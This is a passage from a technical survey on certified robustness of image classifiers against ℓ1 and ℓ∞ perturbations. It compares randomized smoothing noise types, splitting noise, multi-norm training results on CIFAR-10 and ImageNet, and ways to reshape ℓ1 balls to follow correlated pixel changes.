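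The table gives this radius for three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, so λ = √3 for uniform noise.

| Vote share p | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |

Comparing them at the same standard deviation is reasonable because p barely depends on the type of noise. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found this on CIFAR-10 for a family of distributions ranging from Laplace to nearly uniform.

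Laplace noise certifies a larger radius than uniform noise when p is above about 0.94. Uniform noise can certify a radius of at most λ, even when the vote is unanimous, because a shift of 2λ in one feature separates the two cubes completely and a shift of λ can already remove half of the winning class's votes. Uniform noise certifies a larger radius for images with a narrower majority, which are common at the high noise levels that large radii require.

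Yang and colleagues proved that, in any number of dimensions, a cube is the best shape of noise against ℓ1 changes for images whose winning class has barely more than half of the vote. This may seem strange, since Laplace noise has constant density on the surface of every ℓ1 ball. The reason is the cube's width. When noise is spread evenly over a shape, a short shift r moves part of it outside the original outline, and the size of that part is r times the width of the shape as seen from the direction of the shift. The worst ℓ1 shifts run along the axes. In two dimensions, a square with an area of 1 is 1 wide from those directions, whereas a diamond with the same area is 1.41 wide, so less of the square's noise moves outside. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, other distributions with cube-shaped density contours matched uniform noise but didn't beat it.

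The noise width λᵢ can also differ between features. The same calculation then limits the sum of |vᵢ|/λᵢ, which describes a stretched ℓ1 ball. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) scales noise by image region in this way.

### Splitting noise and an exact certificate

When noise is added independently to each of the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, there are too many possible noisy copies to evaluate them all. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) solved this problem by replacing added noise with random cuts.

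For each feature i, the method draws a cut sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ. If the cut is below 1, it divides the range [0,1] into two parts, and the feature's value becomes the midpoint of the part that contains it. If the cut is above 1, the feature becomes 0.5 whatever its original value. This assumes that λ is at least 0.5. For smaller λ, the range has several cuts, spaced 2λ apart.

Suppose that λ = 0.5 and that a feature is 0.3 in one image and 0.5 in another. With a cut at 0.8, both values become 0.4. With a cut at 0.4, they become 0.2 and 0.7. The noisy values differ only if the cut falls between 0.3 and 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2.

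In general, a change of |vᵢ| survives the noise with probability |vᵢ|/(2λ), at most. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The two noisy images therefore differ somewhere with a probability of at most r/(2λ), and when they don't differ, the base classifier gives both the same answer. Each class's vote share can change by at most r/(2λ), exactly as with uniform noise. If the top two classes have shares p₁ and p₂, the answer stays the same for

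r < λ(p₁ − p₂).

The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, so the cuts in different features can depend on each other in any way, as long as each cut is uniform on its own. This lets Levine and Feizi draw a single random number and compute each feature's cut by adding a fixed offset to it, wrapping around at 2λ.

Colour values in an ordinary image file lie on a scale of 255 steps, so a cut's effect depends only on which two adjacent values it falls between. The single random number therefore has 2λ × 255 distinct settings, or about 3,090 at the highest noise level in the experiments (a standard deviation of 3.5 for uniform noise). Independent cuts would have 3,090 to the power of 3,072 combinations. The classifier can run through all 3,090 settings and compute the vote exactly, so the certificate is deterministic. It also doesn't require an absolute majority. For example,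 a class with 40% of the vote whose nearest rival has 15% receives a radius of 0.25λ, whereas the standard sampling procedure would abstain.

The offsets are necessary because, at that noise level, the cut lies above 1 in about 92% of cases. If every feature shared the same cut, about 92% of the copies would be plain grey and therefore useless. With different offsets, each copy keeps some information about roughly 8% of the colour values.

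Using the same random value for every feature fails when the noise is added. Levine and Feizi give an example with two features and a base classifier that checks whether the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same random shift to both features doesn't change their difference, so the noise has no effect. The images (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) are only 0.4 apart in the ℓ1 norm, but the vote goes from 100% for the first to 0% for the second. A shared cut does not cancel because it removes information from both features.

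This method uses correlated noise but doesn't assume that the attacker's changes are correlated. The correlation in the noise makes the calculation short enough to finish, and the certificate still covers the ordinary ℓ1 ball.

Voráček and Hein (2023) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that smoothing proofs based on sampling can also fail because computers round numbers. In their example, the procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point although an adversarial example lay 0.8 away. They also constructed false certificates for CIFAR-10. The exact count for splitting noise should be much less exposed to this problem, because it depends on whether a colour value lies above or below a cut. The cuts sit halfway between the possible values, where rounding can't change the result.

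### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows the verified accuracy, in per cent, that each method reached between 2019 and 2021. The first two rows for CIFAR-10 and both rows for ImageNet come from Yang and colleagues, who used the same training for the Laplace certificate as for their own. The other rows come from Levine and Feizi. Stability training penalises the network if its outputs for a noisy image and the original differ.

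| Dataset and noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 24 | 11 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 51 | 33 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 71 | 53 | 42 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, splitting | 72 | 56 | 47 | 39 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 31 | 22 | 17 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 46 | 37 | 28 |

Each entry in a row uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. The splitting-noise classifier that does best at radius 0.5 labels 81.5% of unchanged images correctly. The one that does best at 4.0 verifies 36.5% of images at that radius but labels only 55% of unchanged images correctly. Splitting noise also beat uniform noise on ImageNet at all three noise levels Levine and Feizi tested.

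At moderate noise levels, most of the advantage of splitting noise comes from computing the vote exactly. At high levels, it comes mainly from the noisy images being easier to classify. When λ is large, added uniform noise produces a wide range of values that are equally likely for every original colour, and the network has to learn to ignore all of them. With splitting noise, it only has to ignore the value 0.5. Splitting noise also makes certification faster, averaging 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples.

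Smoothing compares well with bound propagation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the simplex method's best certified accuracy was 59.4%, on a network with 81.4% accuracy on unchanged images. Splitting noise reached 72% at the same radius with almost the same accuracy on unchanged images, and both certificates are deterministic. The networks and training differed, so the 13-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the proof method. The smoothed classifier also has to run its network about 660 times for every prediction, even when no certificate is needed, whereas a network certified by the simplex method runs once.

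The certified radii are still small compared with the budgets that researchers use for attacks. Croce and Hein used a radius of 12, which splitting noise cannot certify at any of the tested noise levels. Even a unanimous vote at the highest level certifies a radius of only λ = 6.06.

### Using the pixel range

All of these radii allow for images that cannot exist. In the worst case for uniform noise, the attacker puts the whole change into one feature, but a colour value limited to [0,1] can't change by 1.39. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) derives new formulas that take this limit into account, and reports significantly larger ℓ1 certificates for the same classifiers and noise.

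The shared volume of two cubes can explain such a gain. With uniform noise of standard deviation 1 and p = 0.9, the cubes must share more than 60% of their volume. If every feature starts at 0.5, none can move by more than 0.5. The attacker does best by moving three features by 0.5 and a fourth by about 0.15, for a radius of 1.65. If every feature starts at 0 or 1, the attacker can move one feature by 1 and a second by 0.54, for a radius of 1.54. The radius for any other image falls between these two values, so it is always above the ordinary radius of 1.39.

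The improvement comes from multiplying the overlaps of separate features, which requires noise that is independent across features. If one random number determines all the cuts in splitting noise, the events that reveal different changes may be mutually exclusive. The union bound can then be exact, and forcing the attacker to use several features gives no improvement in the worst case.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

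Much recent work on smoothing measures only ℓ2 radii. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024), for example, limits the Lipschitz constant of a network's first layer and adds Gaussian noise to that layer's output. It verified 43.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1. An ℓ1 ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so this result also holds for ℓ1, but it is well below the 63% that splitting noise reached at an ℓ1 radius of 1.

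Lin and colleagues have the highest ℓ1 scores of 2026. Using the formula for uniform noise, they report 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and 81.0% and 49.9% at a radius of 3.0. They did not train their base networks on noisy images. They compare their results with Laplace and uniform noise from 2019 and 2020, but not with splitting noise.

These scores are not proved in the same way, because the method never counts the real network's votes on noisy images. It runs the network once, approximates its response to noise by a straight line, and uses the slope to build a simple probability distribution over the classes. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution and applies the usual confidence bound. The bound accounts for sampling error, but not for the difference between this distribution and the network's actual votes. Lin and colleagues do bound the error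 of one later step in the approximation, for cases where the noise causes little variation in the network's scores. They derive the method for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 certificates and leave other kinds of noise to future work.

Their own comparison suggests that the difference is large. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and no noisy images in training, ordinary smoothing labelled only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and with enough confidence to answer. The reported figure for the new method is 85.4%, for a network trained the same way. If the new method's bounds on p held for the real vote, sampling that vote 100,000 times would have confirmed most of them.

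The scores are also doubtful for uniform noise because the noise is so large. A radius of 3.0 requires λ to be at least 3, so the noise can move colour values by three times their whole range. Lin and colleagues justify the straight-line approximation for small noise, and it is unlikely to be accurate over such distances. The scores may still be useful as fast estimates, but they are not proofs of the classifier's robustness.

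The splitting-noise results of 2021 and the box-aware certificates of 2023 therefore still appear to be the strongest ℓ1 smoothing results with a valid proof.

### Why the number of features hurts ℓ∞ but not ℓ1

Kumar and colleagues proved that the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as images grow. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d features and compares the total with a threshold. If the noise is independent across features with standard deviation σ, much of it cancels in the total, whose standard deviation is only σ√d. An attacker who raises every feature by t moves the total by td. The attack therefore succeeds once t is on the order of σ/√d, which falls as d rises.

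Independent noise hides a large change to one feature but not a uniform brightening, the extreme case of positive correlation, because the noise averages out when all the features share the same change.

For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers any perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1.28. On a CIFAR-10 image, this includes a uniform brightening of up to 0.023, or about six steps on the 255-step scale. On an ImageNet photograph cropped to the usual 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, the largest uniform brightening covered is less than one step.

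Under an ℓ1 limit, the worst base classifier depends on only one feature, and the standard deviation of the noise in that feature doesn't change with the number of features, d, so the radius λ(2p − 1) doesn't depend on d. The table of scores is consistent with this. At a radius of 3.5, uniform noise verified 22% of CIFAR-10 images and 28% of ImageNet images, even though the ImageNet images have about 49 times as many features.

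Kumar and colleagues' bounds for general independent noise give little information about norms with p < 2, such as ℓ1. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers these norms as well and allows any noise, even noise that changes from image to image. It assumes that the certificate uses only the vote share and that the noise doesn't make two images at a distance of 1 completely indistinguishable. When the number of features d is large, the radius can then be at most of the order of 1/√d for ℓ∞, and at most a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2. So the ℓ1 radius need not shrink as d increases, but it can't keep growing either. A certificate can avoid this limit by measuring more about the base classifier than its vote share. Yang and colleagues mention an existing method that does so, with about 100 times as much computation.

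Smoothing can certify the same ℓ1 radius on a large photograph as on a small one, and for images it can do so exactly. It can do neither for ℓ∞, so researchers have a reason to study ℓ1 balls that is unrelated to correlation.

As images get larger, a constant ℓ1 radius allows a smaller change per pixel when the change is spread over the whole image. A radius of 4 is enough to brighten a whole CIFAR-10 image by a third of an 8-bit intensity step, but an ImageNet image by less than a hundredth of a step.

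Choosing the noise to suit the ℓ1 ball makes this worse. With uniform noise of standard deviation 1, brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by one step means that the cubes of noise around the original and brightened images share only 3% of their volume. At p = 0.9, the exact limit for such brightening is about 0.15 steps, and the bound by Kumar and colleagues shows that no vote share could raise it above 0.29. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation and vote share covers 40 times as much brightening, while its radius for a change to a single feature is only 8% smaller. The noise that gives the best ℓ1 scores is therefore a poor choice for features that rise and fall together. Noise that resembles the expected changes, such as random flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels, gives certificates for sets of changes other than the ℓ1 ball.

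## Does protection against ℓ1 changes also protect against ℓ∞ changes?

A certificate against ℓ1 changes, which can be large in a few features, covers very little of the ℓ∞ case, where small changes can affect many features. The reverse is also true, and networks trained to resist one kind of change often fail against the other. An analyst who doesn't know how an attacker's changes depend on each other therefore can't rely on one certificate to cover both cases.

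### What one certificate implies about the other

For an image with d input values, the ℓ1 norm of a change is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most d times that norm. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r is therefore also an ℓ1 certificate of radius r, but an ℓ1 certificate of radius r guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of r/d. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3072, a common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ1 radius of 0.031, and an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00016.

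Larger radii don't solve the problem. An ℓ∞ ball that contains an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 also contains every possible image, so a classifier robust across that ℓ∞ ball would have to give every image the same label. An ℓ1 certificate would need a radius of 96.4 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but splitting noise can certify an ℓ1 radius of at most 6.06 at the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested.

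No better conversion between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii holds for every classifier. If a linear score depends on only one feature, its exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii are equal. If it weights all d features equally, its ℓ1 radius is d times its ℓ∞ radius.

### Why resisting both can be impossible

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no classifier can resist both small ℓ1 changes and small ℓ∞ changes. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The other d features, which are weak, are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is a constant divided by √d.

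When d = 3,072 and η = 2/√d, or about 0.036, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of 111 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 55, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands any ℓ∞ change below 1, but an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn x₀ from 1 to −1. A classifier that uses only the sum of the weak features is vulnerable to ℓ∞ changes instead. An ℓ1 attacker with the same budget can shift the sum by at most 2, which lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 97.5%. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η, or 0.072, can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the mean of the sum from 111 to −111 and lowers accuracy to 2.3%.

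This ℓ∞ attack shifts all the weak features together, by the same amount and in the same direction. Its ℓ1 size is 222, so an ℓ1 limit of 2 excludes it.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't protect a classifier against both attacks. Suppose the label is 1 and the ℓ1 attacker reverses x₀. The classifier receives x₀ = −1 with probability p₀, along with weak features centred on η. Now suppose the label is −1 and the ℓ∞ attacker raises every weak feature by 2η. Again x₀ is −1 with probability p₀, and the weak features are centred on η. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases but the labels differ, so the classifier's error rates on the two cases add up to at least 1. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The error rate averaged over both attacks is therefore at least one half, which is no better than always answering 1.

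Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that this model is much simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for images.

### How much accuracy the conflict costs on images

The conflict was much milder in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which limited ℓ∞ changes to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes to about 7.8. The last column shows accuracy against an attacker who uses whichever kind of change works better on each image.

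| Training attacks | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under either attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| The more damaging of the two for each image | – | 61.1% |

The network trained only on ℓ1 attacks was 66.2% accurate under them. If protecting against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks did not conflict, a single network could have reached that accuracy against both, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Training on ℓ1 attacks also gave far more ℓ∞ resistance than the relationship between the norms guarantees, since even a perfect ℓ1 certificate of 7.8 covers an ℓ∞ change of less than one step.

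The MNIST results were worse. A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was right only about half the time when the attacker could choose among them. This failure came partly from the conflict between norms and partly from inadequate training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. To resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, the network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ1 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there, so gradient-based attacks don't find the change. The network therefore appeared to resist the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, but attacks that don't need gradients defeated it.

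Later work used larger limits on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) started with a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. It was 48.1% accurate at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but only 7.7% accurate at an ℓ1 limit of 12. They then trained it for three more passes through the data, alternating between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, which raised its ℓ1 accuracy to 48.7% and lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy to 44.3%. Against an attacker who could also use ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, it was 42.2% accurate.

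*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) identifies ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as the pair of norms most in conflict. Its training method reached 53.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet against all three kinds of attack (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). *S2O* (2026) reports a further improvement on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. A network can therefore learn to resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes to a useful degree, but these figures measure accuracy under attack and don't prove that a network resists every change within the allowed limits.

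### The convex hull of both balls

An attacker might also combine the two kinds of change, for example by using half of the ℓ1 budget and half of the ℓ∞ budget on the same image. All such mixtures together form the convex hull of the two balls. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, but it lowered the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 61.1% to 58.0%.

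In *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), Croce and Hein used the convex hull of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball to derive certificates for every norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. An affine classifier, whose score is a linear function plus a constant, separates two classes with a flat boundary. If both balls lie on the correct side, so does every line segment connecting them, which means a guarantee for both balls extends to their convex hull.

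Let the radii be ε₁ and ε∞, with ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞ so that neither ball contains the other. The largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞.

The formula follows from dual norms. If the score is 1 at the original image, the ℓ1 certificate means that no weight exceeds 1/ε₁ in magnitude, and the ℓ∞ certificate means that the magnitudes sum to at most 1/ε∞. The ℓp radius is 1 divided by the ℓq norm of the weights. This radius is smallest when as many weights as possible have magnitude 1/ε₁ and any remainder is on one more feature. In the formula, ε₁/ε∞ − α is the number of these full-sized weights, and α^q accounts for the remainder.

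The three-feature classifier with weights (3, −1, 2) and a score of 0.9 has an ℓ1 radius of 0.3 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. Their ratio is 2, so α = 0, and the formula guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. The true ℓ2 radius is 0.24. The union of the two balls, without their convex hull, guarantees only 0.18.

The difference is greater for images because the hull's radius doesn't shrink as d grows. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the union of the balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.22, while the hull contains one of radius 0.61, which is more than the commonly used ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

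### Applying the hull to ReLU networks

A ReLU network is affine within any region of inputs where no ReLU switches on or off, and each region has flat boundaries. For a given image, Croce and Hein use dual norms to calculate the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances to the nearest boundary of its region and to the nearest boundary between classes. In each norm, they use the smaller of the two distances as the radius of a ball around the image. Both balls lie on the correct side of every boundary, so their convex hull does too. Putting the two radii into the formula gives a certified ℓp radius for every p between 1 and ∞.

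These certificates are useful only if the region around an image is large. The paper's training method, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty when any of the nearest boundaries is within a target ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance of a training image. It has no separate ℓ2 term. To certify the trained networks, Croce and Hein used existing verifiers, which can also cover inputs outside the image's own region. Distant boundaries help these verifiers because fewer ReLUs can switch on or off within the ball.

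On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, verified accuracy for all three balls together was 35.4%. Accuracy under attack was 36.2%, so only 0.8% of images were left undecided. No other training method in the comparison exceeded 2% verified accuracy. However, the network labelled only 53.0% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 76.7% after ordinary training. Croce and Hein (2021) describe the approach as limited to small networks and relatively small radii.

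### Certified training for several norms

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduced a training method called CURE. It searches for one adversarial example under an ℓ2 limit and another under an ℓ∞ limit, places a small box around each, and uses bounds on the network's outputs over each box to compute the training loss. The full version also encourages the bounds for the two norms to be similar on images where the network is already provably robust, and adds useful parts of the updates from ordinary training.

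CURE doesn't train on ℓ1 changes because, according to Jiang and colleagues, ℓ1 certification has looser bounds, takes more computation and has less mature tools. They did, however, certify the finished networks for ℓ1 with α,β-CROWN. Their results are an exception to the apparent lack of published ℓ1 results from branch-and-bound verifiers.

The table gives verified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, except in the column for unchanged images.

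| Training | Unchanged images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE, starting from the ℓ∞ network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The most direct evidence comes from the network trained for ℓ2, which the verifier proved robust to ℓ1 changes on 75.8% of images and to ℓ∞ changes on none. The verifier can fail to find a proof even when the network is robust, so an attack might not succeed on every image. But the corners of this ℓ∞ ball are 1.74 from its centre in Euclidean distance, more than three times the ℓ2 radius used in training.

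With smaller radii, the conflict almost disappears. At 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1, the network trained only for ℓ∞ had a verified accuracy of 60.3%, both for the ℓ∞ ball alone and for all three balls together. Every image certified for ℓ∞ was therefore also certified for ℓ1, at a radius 64 times the one that the ℓ∞ certificate guarantees. CURE raised the verified accuracy for all three balls only to 61.2%.

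The ℓ2-trained network for these smaller radii had a verified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 72% for splitting noise. Its verified accuracy for the ℓ∞ ball was 5.8%. A network can therefore have high verified accuracy against ℓ1 changes but very low verified accuracy against ℓ∞ changes.

### Smoothing for several norms

Smoothing has the same difficulty because different noise suits different norms. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) adds different amounts of noise to different features and tests protection against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes separately. Laplace noise gave the best results for ℓ1 and Gaussian noise for ℓ∞.

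Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, obtain ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates from one classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise. They estimate both the vote share and its gradient, which measures how quickly the vote share changes as the image changes. The ℓ1 certificate needs only the gradient's largest entry and its Euclidean length, which they estimate from 200,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image. Using the gradient substantially increases the ℓ1 radius for Gaussian noise, though uniform noise still does better.

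An improved ℓ∞ certificate requires estimating the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the number of samples needed grows with the number of features, d. In practice, Mohapatra and colleagues therefore still use the ℓ2 radius divided by √d for ℓ∞. An experiment with four million samples per CIFAR-10 image produced only a small improvement.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes but not ℓ∞. Its method takes one vote among the classifier's predictions on copies of the image with Gaussian noise, and another on copies with uniform noise. If the votes agree, the method returns the larger of the two certified radii for each norm; otherwise it abstains. For a classifier with about 60% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, the average certified radius was 0.783 for ℓ1 and 0.742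 for ℓ2, counting misclassified images as zero. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 0.734 for both.

The combined certificate is weaker than an ordinary one because, within the larger radius, only one of the two votes is guaranteed to stay the same. An attacker may be able to change the other and force the classifier to abstain.

The Gaussian vote also implies an ℓ∞ certificate. Dividing its average ℓ2 radius of 0.742 by √3,072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.013, or about 3.4 steps of 1/255. Dividing the average ℓ1 radius of 0.783 by 3,072 gives less than a tenth of a step.

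### Do both certificates together cover a brightness shift?

Suppose that a classifier has certificates of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ at a CIFAR-10 image. The ℓ∞ certificate covers a uniform brightening of up to eight steps of 1/255, while the ℓ1 certificate covers just under one step, so together they still cover only eight. The convex hull of the two certified regions doesn't extend any further in this direction either, because a linear classifier with equal weights on all features can satisfy both certificates and change its answer just beyond eight steps.

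The ℓ1 certificate also adds little for random changes spread over the whole image. For the Gaussian changes considered earlier, with equal variances and equal correlations, the ℓ∞ certificate covers 95% of cases up to a standard deviation of about 1.9 steps if the features are independent and about 4 steps if they are perfectly correlated. The ℓ1 certificate's limits are about 1.2 and 0.5 steps, respectively. The ℓ∞ certificate is therefore the better choice for such changes when their correlation is uncertain.

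The ℓ1 certificate is useful when features move together in a small part of the image. If a patch of 5 × 5 pixels brightens uniformly, 75 colour values change equally, and the ℓ1 certificate covers a shift of about 40 steps in each. When fewer than 383 features (about an eighth of the image) change equally, the ℓ1 certificate covers a larger shift than the ℓ∞ certificate. For an affine classifier, the hull also covers combinations, such as a uniform brightening of four steps with a further 20 steps in that patch. For a neural network, robustness to this combination must be proved separately unless the network is affine over the whole region.

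CURE certifies less generous radii, 1.0 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. At these radii, the ℓ1 certificate allows larger equal changes than the ℓ∞ certificate only when fewer than 32 features change, or about ten pixels. Jiang and colleagues also used a separate verifier to test brightness shifts combined with slight rotation, scaling and contrast changes. The brightness shifts were at most 0.001 on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of one 8-bit intensity level, and at most 0.01 on MNIST, about two and a half levels.

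## Can an ℓ1 ball be reshaped to follow a known correlation?

An ℓ1 ball can follow a known correlation if its budget limits patterns of joint change instead of changes to single features. A uniform brightening then counts as one change, however many pixels the image has. Existing proof methods still work after this substitution. However, published experiments on images have mostly stretched the ball along single features, which doesn't make features change together.

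### A budget for patterns

Let each column of a matrix A describe one pattern of change, with an entry for every feature. The attacker chooses an amount zⱼ of each pattern, so the perturbation is

δ = Az, with ‖z‖1 ≤ ε.

At each corner of the ball for z, the attacker uses the whole budget on one pattern in one direction. Multiplying by A turns these corners into the columns of A and their negatives, scaled by ε. Every other z in the ball is a weighted average of corners, and Az is the same weighted average of the scaled columns and their negatives. The permitted set is therefore the convex hull of the patterns and their negatives, scaled by ε. If each feature has its own pattern, which changes only that feature by one unit, this set is the ordinary ℓ1 ball.

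Suppose there are three features and two patterns. The first column of A is (1, 1, 1), which brightens everything equally, and the second is (1, 0, 0), which changes only the first feature. With ε = 0.1, the permitted set is a flat parallelogram with corners at ±(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and ±(0.1, 0, 0). All three features can rise by 0.1 at once, whereas the ordinary ℓ1 ball of the same radius lets them rise together by only 0.033 each. An attacker who splits ε equally between the patterns reaches (0.1, 0.05, 0.05). The second and third features always change by the same amount because their entries are equal in each pattern.

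For a linear score with weights w, one unit of pattern aⱼ changes the score by w·aⱼ, so the worst possible change is ε times the largest |w·aⱼ|. For the three-feature classifier with weights (3, −1, 2) and a score of 0.9, the score falls by 4 per unit of uniform darkening but only 3 per unit of darkening in the first feature alone. The new certificate therefore holds for every ε below 0.9/4 = 0.225, which is the exact limit for uniform darkening. Neither the ordinary ℓ1 certificate nor the ℓ∞ certificate reached this limit.

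The features in the reshaped set are statistically correlated. If z is uniformly distributed over its ball, its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the covariance matrix of δ is a multiple of AAᵀ. In the example, the correlation is 1 between the second and third features and 0.71 between the first feature and either of the others.

However, a correlation does not determine the shape of the reshaped ball. Suppose two features have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The patterns 0.95·(1, 1) and 0.32·(1, −1) produce this correlation, but so do (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6). The first pair lets both features rise together by 0.95ε, and the second by only 0.75ε. The correlation alone gives no reason to prefer either pair. An ellipsoid avoids this choice because the covariance matrix fixes its shape. An ℓ1 budget makes more sense when the patterns have a meaning, such as a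 change in overall brightness.

### Running an ℓ1 verifier on the new set

A network's first layer computes Wx + b, where W contains its weights. For x = x₀ + Az, this equals

(WA)z + (Wx₀ + b),

which is a layer of the same kind with z as its input. An ℓ1 verifier can run on this modified network without any other change. In CROWN's final step, the largest |v·aⱼ| takes the place of the largest |vᵢ|. The simplex method writes the image as x₀ + εAMz instead of x₀ + εMz, where z now contains the budget shares. With 20 patterns, the simplex has 41 corners, compared with 6,145 for single-feature changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

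Singh and colleagues don't discuss this extension, but it follows from their theorem, which allows any linear operation before the ReLU. Their recipe classifier is nearly an example of it. The classifier represents each word by a list of numbers, stored as a column of a matrix E. Its input is Ex, where x contains each word's share of the text, so raising one word's share changes many entries of Ex together in a fixed pattern.

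When a photograph brightens, a colour value already at 1, the top of the pixel range, stays there while the others rise. This clipped change still lies inside any ordinary ball that contains the full brightening, because clipping only makes some entries smaller, but it can lie outside a set that contains only uniform brightening. A verifier can handle this by adding a layer that clips each value u to the range from 0 to 1, since the clipped value equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1).

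### The factor model from robust optimisation

Bertsimas and Sim treat correlated data in the same way. They write each uncertain coefficient as its expected value plus a weighted sum of independently varying factors, and they place their budget on those factors. The weights of one factor correspond to one column of A. The only difference is that each factor must also stay between −1 and 1.

A linear score is also linear in the factors, so their probability bound still applies, with the number of factors m in place of the number of features. The risk that random factors do more damage than the budget allows is at most exp(−Γ²/(2m)). To bring this bound below 1%, Γ must be about 9.6 for ten factors and 30 for a hundred. With ten factors, that is almost the same as letting every factor reach its limit at once. This argument justifies a small budget only when there are many independent factors.

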